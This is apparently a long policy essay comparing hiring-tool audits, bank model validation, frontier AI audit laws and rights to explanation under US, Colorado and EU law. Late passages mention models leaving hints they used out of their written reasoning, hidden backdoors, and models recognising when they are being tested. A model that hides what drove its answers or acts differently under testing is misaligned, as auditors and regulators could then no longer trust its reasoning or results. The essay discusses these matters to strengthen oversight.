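The law covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion in the city. A tool counts only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

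Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30 per cent each. The law applies, but it would stop applying if the employer moved ten points from the score to the interview, even with the same software and applicants.

Under New York City's law, an employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, can't work for the employer or the vendor, and can't have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), its guide to the law. A vendor can commission one audit for many customers, but an employer that has already used the tool may rely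 on that audit only after contributing its own data.

The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This is easy to calculate but can hide a disparity. In the earlier example of women scoring slightly below men on average, an audit of equal numbers of men and women would report a ratio of about 0.85, even for the employer whose high passing score produced an actual ratio of 0.65.

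The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and the ratios. It must also report how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a low one. In one of the city's own worked examples, software scores applicants for "culture fit", and 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. An employer that posted these results could keep using the tool under Local Law 144, although it might lose a lawsuit under the ordinary discrimination statutes.

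### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students search for the posted audits in the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list that combined companies that had hired Cornell graduates, large providers of internships and employers already known to have posted an audit. The students acted as job-seekers and spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

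The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. These counts may overstate how often employers in general post these documents, because the list included employers already known to have posted them. But the students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices emailed to applicants.

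The study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may use no such software, and others may use it in a way that falls outside the definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs in order to comply.

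Employers' discretion over whether the law applies is the main cause, because it makes every other problem harder to detect. Applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score, so they have no basis for a complaint. The rule also lets employers avoid an audit by changing the weights on paper, which costs less than the audit.

Fear of lawsuits is another likely cause. An employer could owe at most $547,500 for a year of one continuous violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who might sue. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low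 ratios before the students began, though Wright and colleagues could not find out why. Selective posting would explain the scarcity of low ratios well, but the data can't prove it.

The law also places the duty on employers, who often can't carry it out properly. Most lease their software from vendors, and usually neither the employer nor its auditor has access to the vendor's code and training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders but has no such power over a vendor in another state.

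*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later examined a larger sample and found problems in the audits themselves. The researchers collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports, covering about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because the city has no central collection. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, erasing the earlier figures needed to tell whether anything had improved.

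Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported ratios that would satisfy the four-fifths guideline, but that missing demographic data could often have changed the result. In the city's worked example, a résumé screener selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. The auditor leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 30 of them were Black applicants whom the software rejected, and nothing else changed, the ratio would be 0.78, below four-fifths.

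### The comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's first two years of enforcing its AI hiring law. The city's consumer and worker protection department had found one problem among 32 companies with posted audits. The comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

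The comptroller also tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore not evidence that employers were complying.

The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all of them had posted something. The comparison therefore shows how badly the city checked posted audits, but it can't be used to estimate how many employers failed to post a required audit. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, report that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting.

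The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to pursue all 17 potential violations. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. If the comptroller is right, the city could fix much of the enforcement problem without new legislation.

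Frontier AI law avoids the worst of New York's problem with scope. A regulator can ask a company how much computing power it used and what it earned, and the law covers only a handful of companies. New York and Illinois also require large developers to register with the state, so each state will have a list of the companies that should comply. However, developers have discretion over the standards they are audited against, because they write the frameworks that auditors will use.

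### Model validation in banks

Banks had independent checks on their models long before New York's employers did. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on managing the risks of statistical models, including those used in lending. Under the guidance, a validator examines whether the model's design is sound, monitors its performance and compares its predictions with actual outcomes. The validator may work for the bank but should be independent of the people who built the model.

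The regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) on the ground that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance is also weaker for the models it does cover. Banks will face no supervisory criticism for ignoring it, and Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* describes a more flexible approach to the organisational independence of validators.

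Because of the exclusion, the guidance stops covering a bank's scoring model if the bank replaces it with a general-purpose one, even though the new model helps make the same decision about the borrower. Comparing predictions with repayments would work equally well on either model, but checking the design would work less well on the general-purpose one, because it has no short list of chosen variables whose use the bank can defend. The regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. For now, regulators of frontier AI can't borrow a tested method of validation from banking.

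### The audit clause in frontier law

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 to check their compliance with the statute. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passage. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risk. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "a self-described policy commitment".

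Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, each developer must have an outside auditor examine every year whether it has substantially complied with the act. The auditor must describe any material departures, explain the reasons for them and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. Because the act requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, the auditor must also check whether the company has kept the commitments in its own framework.

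A compliance audit of this kind can catch a developer that skipped a test it had promised to run. But auditors can find breaches more easily when commitments are clear, which gives a cautious legal department a reason to write vague ones.

The EU's Code of Practice relies on capability evaluations instead. A provider that signs it must test its model for systemic risks and have qualified independent evaluators do so too. It does not need the independent evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early enough and could not find anyone suitable. The last exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a provider that starts looking late or is too selective could end up relying on it.

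U.S. Representative Obernolte's June draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* includes a section on audits and assessments by independent verification organizations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would require large developers, defined as those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI over three years, to undergo a yearly audit of compliance with their frameworks. Very large developers, defined as those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain a licensed verification organization, which would report at least every six months.

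The verification organization has a much harder job than the auditor. It must judge whether the developer's controls are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organization would have to compare, for example, faster drug discovery with a small chance of a pandemic, taking account of the probability and size of both. The bill leaves the organization to propose a method and the Commerce Department to approve it. Two competent organizations could agree about every test result for a model and still reach opposite conclusions about whether its controls are adequate.

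OpenAI backed the plan for independent reviews, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new requirements for third-party audits of frontier developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, so Congress could have displaced Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place. Trahan's revised version keeps the verification organizations but, as Transformer reported in December, would not override stronger state laws.

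Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses verification organizations, alongside federal approval before release. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would give that job to government evaluators, who would not depend on developers for fees.

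Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Reuters reported on 3 December that the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors should be in place.

| Law or proposal | Who examines | What they examine | Status |
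|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Outside auditor, yearly | Compliance with the statute | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft (California) | Outside auditor, from 2030 | Compliance by large developers | Clause removed before passage |
| Code of Practice (EU) | Independent external evaluators | Systemic risks of a model | Voluntary |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Outside auditor, yearly | Compliance with the statute, including the framework | Audits from 2028 |
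| FRONTIER Act, July version (US) | Outside auditor, yearly; verification organization for the largest developers | Compliance with the framework; adequacy of risk controls | Bill, since revised |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (US) | Verification organizations | Risk controls | Bill |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Verification organizations, with federal approval before release | Advanced models and their developers | Bill |
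| SAFE AI Act (US) | Government evaluators inside companies | Advanced models and their developers | Discussion draft |
| White House accord (US) | Outside auditors | Internal controls, to standards due in January 2027 | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

Drafters of frontier laws copied these clauses from one another. The July FRONTIER Act's list of what an audit report must contain matches Illinois's list item by item, down to the phrase "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Two years earlier, SB 1047 had included the same assessment of internal controls and senior staff.

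Audits of frontier models and of hiring tools both borrow from financial auditing. The FRONTIER Act requires a verification organization to report any "material weakness", the accountants' term for a serious flaw in a company's internal controls, and requires a "lead assessment partner" to sign the report. New York City's ban on hiring-tool auditors with a direct or a material indirect financial interest closely follows the federal rule on the independence of accountants. The frontier clauses contain no sign that they were drawn from the hiring audits.

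### Three million clean trials

Hiring audits look for gaps of several percentage points between groups, which a few thousand applications can reveal. An auditor who counts a frontier model's failures is looking for events that should almost never happen, so a run of tests with no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of failing on each trial, where a failure means giving useful help with a weapon. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The auditor finds the 95 per cent upper bound on p by setting this equal to 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small, so the bound is about 3/n.

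A model that completes 300 trials without a failure might still fail once in 100 attempts, and one that completes 3,000 might still fail once in 1,000. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, the auditor needs about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the auditor needs about 4.7 million.

Running three million trials is affordable if each is a short question, since at one cent each they would cost $30,000. But if each trial were a task that took an agent an hour, they would take more than 340 years of running time, and nobody could recruit three million novices for a laboratory experiment.

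The main problem, which cheaper computing won't solve, is that real misuse does not resemble a random sample. The formula assumes that trials are independent and that the failure rate is the same in testing and in use. Three million rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to three million. A job applicant takes whatever result the software gives, while an attacker keeps trying, changes the wording and tells other people what worked. Someone may find a way round the safeguards the week after the audit, and the failure rate for everyone who reads about it will then differ from the one the auditor measured.

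Even an unskilled attacker can succeed through persistence. If a model passes 3,000 trials without a failure, that is just enough to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. By the same calculation, a person who made 3,000 attempts at that failure rate would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. An auditor therefore has to run many more tests than the number of attempts all attackers together are likely to make.

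To estimate a catastrophe rate from a failure rate, the auditor would also have to estimate what share of the people who got a dangerous answer would be able and willing to use it. Most would lack the skill or the intention.

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do a particular thing at all. One clear success shows that it can, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because other testers might have given the model better tools or instructions. These evaluations can therefore help a regulator learn when extra safeguards are needed, but they are little help in certifying that a model is safe.

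### Who pays the auditor

In New York City, the company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor, and the same will be true in Illinois. Illinois and the July FRONTIER Act both forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, and both bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. New York City's definition of an independent auditor also excludes financial interests but does not mention fees that depend on the result.

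These rules don't address an auditor's interest in being rehired. A developer that dislikes a strict auditor can hire another. This problem may be worse for frontier AI audits than for audits of hiring tools, because a firm that audits frontier developers might have only four or five clients, rather than hundreds, and could not easily afford to lose one.

The best evidence on independent audits comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Esther Duflo and others, who ran a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully,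 and the plants they audited then polluted less.

A state could copy the random assignment of auditors and the central fund that pays them. Illinois will charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law, and it could collect auditors' pay the same way. Repeat checks would be harder to copy because whether a framework's safeguards are "adequate" is partly a matter of judgement, while a second inspector can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare the readings.

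The July FRONTIER Act would instead discipline verification organizations through their licences. They would have to disclose their funding and show that they were independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report on the market every year. The Commerce Department would revoke an organization's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable controls, unless the organization showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This exception gives organizations a strong reason to raise problems, but also a reason to recommend every remedy they can think of, and a developer with 200 recommendations may find it hard to tell which ones matter.

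Requiring independence also limits the available expertise, since many of the people who know frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates in Illinois at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The firm suggests looking to related fields, including the auditing of algorithms under other laws. Auditors of hiring tools in New York may eventually find work in frontier regulation, although their methods did not shape it.

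### Access and redactions

Local Law 144 leaves access largely to the auditor. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not settle how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. This matters less for impact ratios, which an auditor can calculate from a spreadsheet of applicants and results, but an auditor would need the vendor's help to find out why a ratio was low.

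The frontier clauses give auditors more access. Illinois gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The July FRONTIER Act adds access to records, personnel and systems. In return, developers may require auditors to work on their premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Developers have good reason to impose these limits, because a file on how testers got a model to help with a pathogen is itself dangerous. But an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to support a finding that the developer disputes.

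Documents and interviews are enough for most of a compliance audit, but a capability evaluator needs access to the model itself. A version trained to refuse less is preferable, because the evaluator cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. The evaluator also benefits from seeing the model's intermediate reasoning, and needs enough time and computing power to try more than the obvious approaches. A law that grants access to "materials" does not clearly cover any of this.

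In Illinois, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must also send a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so they first see a version redacted by the audited company. The developer keeps the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The July FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether the regulator gets the full report. Its audit clause has the developer send the Commerce Department a redacted report, but its general clause on redactions requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer publishes in redacted form.

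Verification organizations under the bill, by contrast, would send each assessment to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. They would also have to describe any material limit on their access, so the department would at least know what they had been unable to examine.

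## Notice, explanation and the right to contest

A person refused a loan can't demand the bank's records as an auditor could, so American credit law requires the bank to explain the refusal and gives the person a way to correct the data behind it. Colorado and the EU have extended this idea to other automated decisions. Laws on frontier AI models also rely on disclosure, but developers owe it to the public and the state, and no individual receives reasons or can appeal.

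### A refused loan in the United States

A bank normally has 30 days after receiving a completed loan application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an adverse action notice that gives the specific reasons or explains how to get them. Under the Act's Regulation B, the bank cannot give "internal standards" or a failure to reach its qualifying score as a reason, but it could give "too much debt for your income".

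If the bank relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and disclose any credit score it used, with the main factors that hurt the score. The applicant then has 60 days to ask the bureau for a free copy of their file. If they dispute an entry, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything that is wrong or cannot be verified. Neither statute obliges the bank to reconsider the application, so the applicant usually has to reapply.

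Choosing the principal reasons takes some arithmetic, even with a simple points score. If an applicant scores 155 against a pass mark of 198, for example, the official commentary on Regulation B lets the bank compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
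|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 70 | 74 |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 40 | 42 |
| Time in current job | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| Total | 155 | 200 | 195 |

The applicant lost the most points on debt (25) compared with people who barely passed, but on length of credit history (22) compared with everyone. The bank would probably list both, since the commentary treats up to four reasons as useful. But the main reason still depends on the comparison group, even when anyone can check how the score adds up.

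The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In May 2022 it said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender can't give specific reasons for its decisions. In September 2023 it warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form when the real reason was something else, such as the applicant's purchases. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Whatever their current standing, the two circulars only interpreted a duty that comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the 2026 rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B left that duty in place. A bank that can't explain an AI refusal therefore still breaks the law, though the bureau is probably less likely to pursue it.

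### Whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation must tell people about fully automated decisions when it collects their data, or soon after it gets the data from someone else. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later, including after a decision. All three articles require the organisation to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected.

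Scholars argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have a particular decision explained. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that it would. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the only explicit mention of an explanation "of the decision reached" is in a non-binding recital. They added that an organisation giving notice under Article 13 has not yet decided anything, so it can describe only how the system works in general. They thought Article 15 required no more, since it uses the same words. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that the "meaningful information" the GDPR requires is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision, and a general description of a scoring system is little help with that.

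In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice largely settled the argument over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. The court held that Article 15 gives a genuine right to an explanation of how the system worked and of the result. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data in a form that person can understand. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

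Austrian law had generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the court also held that a country may not impose such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

This right still covers only decisions that software effectively makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act covers more decisions, because it also applies when a human decides on the basis of a high-risk system's output. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. Because the article applies only to systems classified as high-risk, it will probably matter little before the classification rules take effect in December 2027.

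### Colorado's version of the credit notice

Colorado's 2026 statute follows much the same sequence as a credit refusal, and Goodwin says it echoes the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The statute applies from January unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

Under Colorado's law, a deployer must give notice before it uses software that will materially influence a consequential decision. A prominent public notice is enough. After an adverse outcome, which includes a refusal and some offers on materially worse terms, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's part in it, and to explain how to find out the software's name, version, developer and data sources. The person can then ask to correct factual errors and to have the decision reconsidered by a trained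 reviewer who has authority to change it. Reconsideration goes beyond what federal credit law offers, but the deployer owes it only as far as is "commercially reasonable". Seyfarth reports that the attorney general's August draft of the rules would give deployers 45 days to finish the review and require them, where possible, to suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime. Byte Back notes that the rights extend to employees, job applicants and people outside Colorado who seek an opportunity there.

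The notice clause in Colorado's statute does not mention reasons. The August draft rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require deployers to give the "principal reason(s)" with specificity and would not accept an appeal to "internal standards or policies". Both phrases appear in Regulation B, which is good evidence that Colorado borrowed from credit law, though neither law is about frontier models.

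The draft also goes beyond Regulation B by requiring deployers to disclose inferences and scores. In one of its examples, a landlord asks for two months' deposit instead of one because software has predicted that the tenant will damage the property. The landlord would have to disclose the score, 82 out of 100, and the rental history and credit score behind it. The tenant could not demand a correction to the score, because the statute exempts opinions, predictions and scores. They could correct an eviction listed by mistake in the rental history and ask for reconsideration. A tenant whose data is accurate but whose score comes from a bad model can rely only on the human review.

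Businesses dislike the level of detail. In comments on the October interim draft, Crenshaw objected that disclosing scores could help competitors and fraudsters work out how a model works, and asked for disclosure of the categories of underlying data instead. The US Chamber of Commerce also wants deployers to name categories of sources, such as "public records", rather than each court or data broker. But a tenant with a mistaken eviction on file needs to know which broker supplied it. Crenshaw's fallback proposal, under which the deployer would name whoever supplied the data to it directly, is better. Credit law already works this way. The lender names the bureau, and the bureau must identify its own sources on request.

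Colorado's statute lets a deployer withhold a trade secret if it tells the consumer that it is doing so. Nobody automatically checks the trade-secret claim, unlike in the EU. Consumers cannot sue over a bad notice, and the attorney general may have few staff to sue for them. The version of the bill in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) budgeted $46,190 for the Department of Law, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 additional full-time employees.

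California's regulations take effect on the same day. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they entitle people to the system's specific output and an explanation of how it processed their information, but they apply only to decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement.

### Disclosure to the public

Frontier developers report to the public or to regulators rather than to individuals. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices* points out that California's SB 53 requires developers to post their reports on their websites, whereas the EU's rules require them to give similar material to regulators.

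| | Notice to a refused applicant | Frontier report to the public or the state |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find errors, contest the result, do better next time | Compare developers and hold them to their commitments |
| Level of detail | A few reasons from one person's file | Tests and safeguards for a whole model |
| Trade secrets | The formula usually stays secret; in the EU, an authority or court settles disputes | The developer redacts what it publishes |
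| False statement | A reason that did not drive the decision | A misleading account of catastrophic risk, or of compliance with the developer's framework |
| Possible response | Correct the data, seek a review, sometimes sue | Criticise, or ask the state to act |

A refused credit applicant has little use for a 200-page system card, but an official deciding whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons work needs more than the four reasons a lender might give. More detail can also do harm in a public report. A credit applicant who learns how a score works might game it, but a published account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would be available to anyone who wanted to do the same.

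That is a good reason for some of the redactions SB 53 allows, but a company can have several motives for the same redaction. An embarrassing test result may also be a trade secret, and readers see only the developer's justification, which can be vague if more detail would reveal the secret. SB 53 does not require anyone to check redactions routinely.

The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would work well here. The developer would send the disputed passage to a regulator, which would decide whether the public should see it. The procedure doesn't need an individual complainant, but it does need an official with security clearance and enough technical knowledge to recognise a real secret. SB 53 has no equivalent, and this may be the most useful thing frontier law could borrow from the law on individual explanations.

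A false statement is also harder to prove in frontier AI regulation than in automated-decision law. If a bank blames an applicant's debts but the score depended on the length of their credit history, someone with the file can show the stated reason was false. A developer that reports a "low" risk of a catastrophe is making a forecast, which could be wrong even if no catastrophe occurs in the following year and honest even if one does. SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban will therefore work best on claims about the past, such as whether the developer ran a test or followed its framework. Its wording resembles securities law, under which companies also make statements to a whole market rather than to one person.

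### A job applicant rejected by a frontier model

If an employer in Denver asks a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs of 87 applicants for ten interview places (the numbers in one of the August draft's examples), an applicant ranked 40th has a right to an explanation from the employer. The right applies because the ranking influenced a decision about a job, regardless of how the model works.

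The employer may struggle to comply, because a developer whose terms forbid such uses does not have to give it any documentation. Under the August draft, a deployer would still be in breach if it could not explain how the software influenced the decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers could not use a tool whose vendor can't supply the principal reasons for an individual result. The CFPB took the same position on credit in 2022.

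If an employer asks the chatbot why it ranked the applicant 40th, the answer will be fluent but may be untrue. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints about the right answer into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 per cent of the time. Newer models may mention such influences more often, but an employer that passed the chatbot's answer on to the applicant would not know whether it was true.

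The employer could instead change the CV and run the model again, the kind of comparison the Court of Justice suggested. If the model places the applicant in the top ten in 5 of 100 runs, and in 60 of 100 once a two-year employment gap is removed, the gap is a well-supported reason for the rejection. Testing ten features for each of the 77 unsuccessful applicants, at 100 runs per feature, would take 77,000 runs, or $770 at a cent each. The employer would need to keep the model version, the prompt and the other CVs, because each applicant's ranking also depends on the other applicants. Changing one feature at a time can also miss reasons that matter only in combination.

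A simpler solution is to have the model extract facts, such as years of experience and licences held, and apply a fixed rule to them. The employer can then explain the rule exactly, and an applicant can point out errors, such as the model misreading five years as three.

The statute has a serious gap because it excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A manager who reads only a chatbot's summaries of CVs may not have to notify applicants, even if a summary leaves out the one licence the job requires.

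### A bystander with no decision to contest

Suppose an attacker uses a frontier model to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient misses urgent treatment. None of the rights to an explanation would help the patient, because neither the developer nor the model made a decision about them, the attacker didn't need their data, and the hospital's file on them may be accurate.

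The patient could reasonably ask why the safeguards failed. But the answer would concern the developer's conduct and would be the same for every patient in the hospital, so a public accident report would be more suitable than an individual letter of reasons. California is not yet set up to provide such a report. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the California act exempts those reports from public records requests. The patient may therefore learn less about the AI model than a rejected credit card applicant learns about a credit score.

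Frontier developers do make some decisions about individuals. A developer might limit a model's most dangerous biology functions to researchers it has vetted. Much like the credit applicant, a biologist it turns away faces a decision based on a file that may contain a mistake. SB 53 gives the biologist no right to reasons, and Colorado's law does not cover access to AI models. A right to reasons and correction would suit such decisions well. The developer would need to withhold details that could help an impostor pass the vetting, but lenders already face the same problem with fraud.

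### Reasons and inner workings

A reason given to a person connects something in their case to the result, so that they can dispute the result. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network, produces a different kind of finding. For example, researchers might find that a certain pattern of internal activity appears when a model processes deceptive text, and that suppressing the pattern changes the model's answers.

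Describing how a points score works is nearly the same as explaining its decisions, because the formula is the whole mechanism. With a large language model, a description of the mechanism is far from an explanation a person can use. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) calls the translation of internal signals into meaningful concepts a "critical bottleneck". Its example of an unhelpful finding is that "layers 7 and 9 interact together". A developer can't tell from that what to fix, and a rejected applicant would learn even less from it.

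Interpretability research has other limits as a source of legal reasons. Many studies of language models examine how a model picks a single next token (a word or part of one), but an assessment of a CV may run to hundreds of tokens. The field has no agreed standard for a successful explanation. Most methods need access to the model's weights, which an employer using a commercial chatbot does not have. For now, interpretability could at best help a developer check the reasons that an employer finds by changing CVs. The law does not require more than that. The Court of Justice considered a formula an inadequate explanation, and Colorado's human reviewers are entitled to the principal factors behind an output but not to the model's weights.

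Evidence about a model's inner workings is more useful to frontier regulators, because they worry about what the model might do in untested situations. Orgad and colleagues doubt that behavioural testing alone can reveal hidden backdoors, and argue that nobody can fully establish what a model is optimising for without interpretability. They cite Anthropic's analysis of Claude's internal activity during a safety audit as a practical use of this research. The developer has the weights and the specialists, so it doesn't face the main obstacles that an employer does.

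If researchers find internal signs that a model recognises when it is being tested, the developer has good reason to distrust the model's test results. Failing to find such signs is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong pattern. A developer could usefully include either result in a transparency report, but a regulator should not accept a negative result as proof that the model is safe.

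## Human review and human control

Anyone who contests an automated refusal needs a human reviewer with the power to change it. Colorado's new statute provides for such a reviewer, and the EU has restricted decisions made by software alone since the 1990s. Laws on frontier AI models also refer to human oversight and control, but in them those terms usually mean someone's ability to stop a model or to keep a company from building or releasing it.

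### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR derives from Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. Article 15 covered decisions that significantly affected a person and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "personal aspects", such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. The GDPR dropped the condition about personal aspects. GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the current wording, which gives people a right not to be subject to any decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

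The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the word "decision" broadly. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general outline and said that it merely supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation, because the bank that made the decision did not know how the score worked and the bureau would not have to explain it.

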